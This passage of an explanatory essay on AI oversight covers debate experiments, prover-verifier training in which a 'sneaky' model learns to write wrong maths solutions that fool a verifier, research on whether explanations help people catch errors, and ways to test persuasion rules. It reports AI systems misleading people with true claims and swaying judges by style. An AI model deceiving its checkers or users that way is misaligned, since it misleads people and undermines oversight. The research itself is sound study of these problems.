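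Debate also had some success on claims people feel strongly about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions the participants questioned two GPT-4o debaters, and in others they questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued a randomly assigned side. All the systems had reference sources to cite.

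Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear among people with mainstream views but not statistically significant among sceptics. Confidence also matched accuracy better after a debate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with the single adviser. Lower scores are better, but always answering 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the judges of debates.

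The table averages the single adviser's results across sessions in which the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer and sessions in which it disagreed. The effects in these two groups are large and opposite.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

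Debate was much safer than a lying adviser and much less useful than a truthful one. If the adviser argues for the truth with probability p, and people respond to it as they did here, their accuracy will be

84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

People score about 70% with a debate, and they would do better with an adviser once it was right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%. Debate is therefore most useful when a user has little reason to trust the assistant, or when its developers are trying to find out whether they can trust it. Debate is also slow. A session took about 11 minutes, so judging 100 claims would take about 18 hours.

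Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people and debaters based on a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser.

The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because people in the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Those who simply guessed again would have improved on average. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people read these debates, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

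Pooling people's judgements looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help. AI judges didn't reliably benefit from debates either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

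Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could decide a debate. They asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early framing of the case. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. None of the four had a statistically significant effect alone.

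The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which suggests that they did little better than guessing overall. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories may explain some of the difference.

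Judges who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better at the task to begin with, but the result is consistent with the earlier success of verified quotations. An opponent exposes an error when it directs the judge to something he can test. Otherwise the judge has only heard two persuasive cases, and may decide by style or by what he already believed. Tom would learn more from an opponent that told him which section of the leaflet to read than from one that explained platelets as smoothly as the first system had dismissed the danger.

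### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to make a single assistant's answers easier to check. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't do this. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting grade-school maths problems right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

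The researchers' alternative is a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller model called a verifier. The training repeats these steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
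4. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it sees the tricks that fooled the last one.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on how convincing the verifier rates a solution compared with others for the same problem. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect. The sneaky prover's rewards have the opposite signs. Either prover gets −1 for any solution that scores below average.

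Ideally, the verifier would have both "completeness", meaning it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and "soundness", meaning it rejects every incorrect solution a prover could write. For human users, this would mean accepting every correct answer (H = 100%) and no incorrect ones (F = 0%), even from a system trying to deceive them.

Nobody reaches this ideal in practice, but the training seemed to help both people and the verifier. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found its solutions about as easy to judge as those from before the training, though the model had become much better at maths. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues call that part of their human data potentially flawed. We also can't tell from average accuracy whether people caught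 more of the helpful prover's mistakes or just accepted more of its correct solutions.

The model that was easier to check was also less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a loss of about 20 percentage points, with the checkable model getting 60% of problems right and the model trained only on correctness getting 80%. Whether easier checking is worth this loss depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a user catches 90% of the checkable model's 40 errors per 100 problems but none of the other model's 20. She then accepts four wrong answers instead of 20, but gets at most 60 right answers instead of 80.

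Kim and Lee try to avoid the trade-off by splitting the job. They train a "solver" model only to get the right answer, and a "translator" then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a test of grade-school maths with small models, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

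A translated solution may not describe how the solver reached its answer, but someone who can confirm each line of a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explaining a model's reasoning from giving a reader the means to verify its solution.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well the explanations of ordinary models help people, or AI systems standing in for them, to judge answers. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater would have judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the share of correct judgements in each group, averaged across the four with equal weight. A rater who accepted every answer, as Paula does, would score 0.5 no matter how accurate the model was.

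More accurate models didn't score better, and often scored worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. In one model's maths answers, raters who saw explanations caught 72% of the errors they would otherwise have missed. That figure fell to 60% after the model was trained on preferences between answers. Neither rewording the explanations nor matching their wording to the model's confidence helped. The latter result conflicts with Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis, which had suggested that matched wording would help people.

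Most of the raters were AI models, so the results are limited evidence about people. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' agreement with 19 students as high, but it was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them.

Two of the researchers' methods did raise the score, and both added new information. For maths, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, its explanation drew on an outside fact-check. This makes sense because rephrasing an explanation gives the reader nothing new to test it against.

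Another approach is to penalize a model more for errors that people tend to miss. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied this to models that answer questions about images. Most people would notice if a model called a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless", but fewer would notice if it called a beanie a "black beret". The researchers had five people judge each claim within 20 seconds and set the penalty in proportion to the share who got it wrong.

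Across three models, this training improved accuracy on the hard-to-spot questions by 5.8 to 9.7 points compared with training for accuracy alone. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, so the method avoided the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues found. In a small test, ten people who didn't know which model had written each description found errors more often and faster when the model had received the new training. They saw only descriptions that contained errors, so the test can't show whether they would also have accepted more of the correct ones.

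### Testing rules about persuasion

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A rule about persuasion protects users only if it changes what the model does, and some rules are much easier to test than others.

A rule that an assistant must use only true claims is among the easiest to test. The conspiracy experiments already tested such an instruction, which made GPT-4o much less persuasive but still allowed it to mislead people with true claims. To test a rule against misleading omissions, researchers would need to decide in advance what a fair answer must mention, such as ibuprofen's effect on platelets, and then count how often the assistant leaves it out.

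A rule that assistants should support users' independent judgement is vaguer, but it can also be tested. Researchers could randomly assign people an assistant with or without the rule, and vary whether its answers are right. If the rule works, people whose assistant has it should open more sources and reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. After a few weeks, they should also do at least as well as the others when answering new questions without help. An assistant that merely told people to think for themselves might be judged to follow the rule without having these effects.

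A ban on steering users for hidden reasons is harder to test, because a single recommendation may look the same whether it serves the user or the developer. Researchers would have to look for patterns across many conversations, for instance by comparing how often the assistant and independent reviewers recommend the developer's products.

### When the assistant is usually right

One objection to this prompting is that it wastes people's time when the assistant seldom makes mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues' results support the objection. Forcing raised people's accuracy by about 19 percentage points on the meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five on the meals it got right. If those figures held for a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 65% with forcing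 and 69% without it, and forcing would also make them spend longer on each meal.

The objection is weaker against prompts that appear only when an answer is doubtful or important. In the earlier cost-rule example, where each check cost $2, checking every answer just broke even if the assistant was wrong 5% of the time. But suppose the assistant flags ten of every 100 answers, and these include three of its five errors. Checking only those ten costs $20 and prevents $120 of losses.

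This depends on the assistant knowing where it is likely to be wrong, and would miss the two errors the assistant didn't flag. High stakes, as with Ruth's leaflet, can justify prompting people to check even when the assistant shows no sign of doubt.

Occasional prompts to check a random answer would also show users how reliable the assistant is. If a user checked 20 answers picked at random from 400 and caught every error in them, she would have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake if the assistant was right 80% of the time, and a 64% chance if it was right 95% of the time. At $2 each, the 20 checks would cost $40, compared with $800 for checking everything, and would give her a better basis for deciding how often to check the rest.
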